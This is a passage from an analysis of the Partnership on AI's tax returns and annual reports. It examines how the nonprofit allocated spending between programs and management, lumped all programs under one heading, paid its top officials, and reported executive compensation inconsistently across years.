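Only 2024 has both a return and an annual report to compare. If the percentages in the annual report apply to the same total, PAI counted about $310,000 more as program spending in the report than in the return, and about $815,000 less as management. The increase in the last column between 2024 and 2025 may not reflect higher fundraising spending, because the label changed and "partnership development" could cover different work.

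Office costs may explain part of the 2024 gap between the program share of spending in PAI's return, 76%, and the 80% in its annual report. The return's column totals work out only if PAI put $524,547 of its office costs under management, close to the $523,230 it received from tenants. PAI may have treated the space it sublet as overhead. Leaving that $524,547 out of total spending would raise the return's program share to 81%.

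In 2024 PAI assigned between 82% and 83% of each pay line to programs, which suggests that it applied a standard rate. In 2020, by contrast, it assigned all the pay of five listed executives to programs, including that of the executive director and the general counsel. It also appears to have assigned all employee benefits to programs, but only two-thirds of other salaries and none of its payroll taxes.

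PAI counted 70% of staff costs as program spending in 2020. At the 2024 rate, the 2020 program share would have been 71% instead of 63%. Nearly two-thirds of the rise in the program share between 2020 and 2024 could therefore come from how PAI allocated pay, although staff may also have spent more of their time on programs. Counting the five executives' pay as management spending would have cut the 2020 share to 53%.

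The 2020 columns also contain a small error. PAI entered −$7,433 in the program column of one line, so the program total is lower in Part IX than in Part III.

### One heading for all programs

Form 990 asks charities to describe their three largest programs and give the cost of each. PAI put the whole $6,385,283 under "general programs" in 2024. The description names five focus areas:

- AI, labour and the economy
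- AI and media integrity
- fairness, transparency and accountability
- ABOUT ML, a project on documenting machine-learning systems
- safety-critical AI

Readers cannot work out what PAI spent on AI safety, labour or media because none of them has its own amount. The 2020 return also gives only a single total for programs. The 2024 annual report describes PAI's forums, case studies and policy reports by subject, but does not give their costs.

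Madhulika Srikumar, the head of AI safety, earned $164,734 in 2024, and Claire Leibowicz, the head of AI and media integrity, earned $172,816. These salaries are little help in estimating what PAI spent on each area, because the return does not show how many people worked in each area or what else PAI spent there.

About three-quarters of program spending was staff pay and benefits, so donors to PAI's programs are mostly paying for the time of its researchers, policy staff and managers.

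### What the top official earns

Terah Lyons led PAI until January 2021, and Rebecca Finlay succeeded her. The table uses ProPublica's data and shows benefits separately from reportable compensation.

| Year | Top official | Reportable compensation | Benefits and other pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Terah Lyons | $33,989 | $306 | $34,295 |
| 2018 | Terah Lyons | $188,531 | $18,500 | $207,031 |
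| 2019 | Terah Lyons | $223,563 | $0 | $223,563 |
| 2020 | Terah Lyons | $240,516 | $0 | $240,516 |
| 2021 | Terah Lyons (to January) | $153,192 | $3,201 | $156,393 |
| 2021 | Rebecca Finlay | $285,929 | $3,448 | $289,377 |
| 2022 | Rebecca Finlay | $287,273 | $25,241 | $312,514 |
| 2023 | Rebecca Finlay | $355,440 | $51,927 | $407,367 |
| 2024 | Rebecca Finlay | $337,293 | $30,730 | $368,023 |

The 2017 figure almost certainly covers only part of the year. Finlay's 2021 figure may too, but the data do not give her start date. The zeros for benefits in 2019 and 2020 are probably omissions. PAI listed no benefits for any named employee in those years, although it spent $264,737 on employee benefits in 2020.

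Lyons left in January 2021 but received $153,192 that year, more than seven months' pay at her 2020 rate. Samir Goswami, the chief operating officer, left in January 2022 and received $148,716 that year. Both amounts may include severance or unused leave. Filers report severance on Schedule J, so the full returns for those years should help show whether either amount included it.

Finlay's reportable pay rose by 24% in 2023 and fell by 5% in 2024. A one-off payment in 2023 could explain both changes, but ProPublica's data do not separate salary from bonuses. Schedule J for 2024 lists her $337,293 as a single amount, with no separate bonus.

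The top official has not always had the highest reportable pay. Peter Eckersley earned $227,921 in 2019, slightly more than Lyons. In 2022 Maria Manning, the interim chief of finance and operations, received $297,496 and Finlay received $287,273, though Finlay's total with benefits was higher.

Manning received another $291,775 in 2023 and $75,525 in 2024, when she appears to have worked 20 hours a week. PAI listed no benefits for her in any of the three years, which suggests she was a contractor. If so, her fees would also have covered what an employee receives as benefits, so it is fairer to compare her pay with Finlay's total than with Finlay's reportable pay alone.

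Directors usually receive nothing. The exception in ProPublica's data is Esha Bhandari, who received $5,900 in 2024, and the return does not explain why.

### How the board sets pay

The board sets the chief executive's salary using current salaries and market data, and records the process in its minutes. The chief executive proposes the chief operating officer's salary, and the board approves it. That decision is based on outside salary data and PAI's own pay for comparable positions.

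PAI hired an independent firm to assess the top official's pay in 2019 and again in 2023. The second review coincided with the largest increase in Finlay's pay, but the 2024 return does not include the firm's findings or show whether the board acted on them. It also does not list the organisations PAI used for comparison, so readers cannot judge whether the benchmark was reasonable.

Schedule O for 2024 describes the salary review as annual but gives 2023 as the last time it took place. The board may have skipped a year, or PAI may have copied the text from its previous return. Much of the wording is the same as in 2020.

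### Why "executive compensation" misleads

PAI has counted different groups of staff on ProPublica's "executive compensation" line from year to year, so the zero for 2020 is not the only misleading figure there.

| Year | "Executive compensation" | Other salaries and wages | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $240,615 | $628,475 | $869,090 |
| 2019 | $0 | $4,010,339 | $4,010,339 |
| 2020 | $0 | $5,092,880 | $5,092,880 |
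| 2021 | $2,271,554 | $2,233,285 | $4,504,839 |
| 2022 | $867,907 | $3,582,321 | $4,450,228 |
| 2023 | $431,720 | $4,248,530 | $4,680,250 |
| 2024 | $2,290,695 | $3,025,835 | $5,316,530 |

The pay of named staff shows whom PAI counted in this line in some years. The 2018 figure exactly equals the combined pay and benefits of Lyons and Goswami. The 2021 figure is larger than the combined pay and benefits of all ten named employees, so it must include other people or costs. The 2023 figure matches the combined pay and benefits of Finlay and Calvin Phoon, an operations chief who earned only $21,534 from PAI that year.

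The 2024 figure on the line that appears to show executive pay exactly equals the combined pay and benefits of twelve employees. Finlay, the chief executive, is not one of them, so her pay is presumably under other salaries.

Adding the two lines gives a steadier series, from $4.01 million in 2019 to $5.32 million in 2024, but the years may not be fully comparable. The 2019 amount equals everything PAI reported for pay and benefits that year, so it may include benefits that later years list separately. In 2024 the combined figure rose by 14%, while total staff costs rose by only 4%. The separate lines for benefits and payroll taxes fell from $917,572 to $496,728, which suggests that PAI moved some of those costs to the salary lines.

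The total for pay and benefits in Part I of the return avoids this problem. It was $5,709,565 in 2020, $5,597,822 in 2023 and $5,813,258 in 2024, a rise of 2% in four years.
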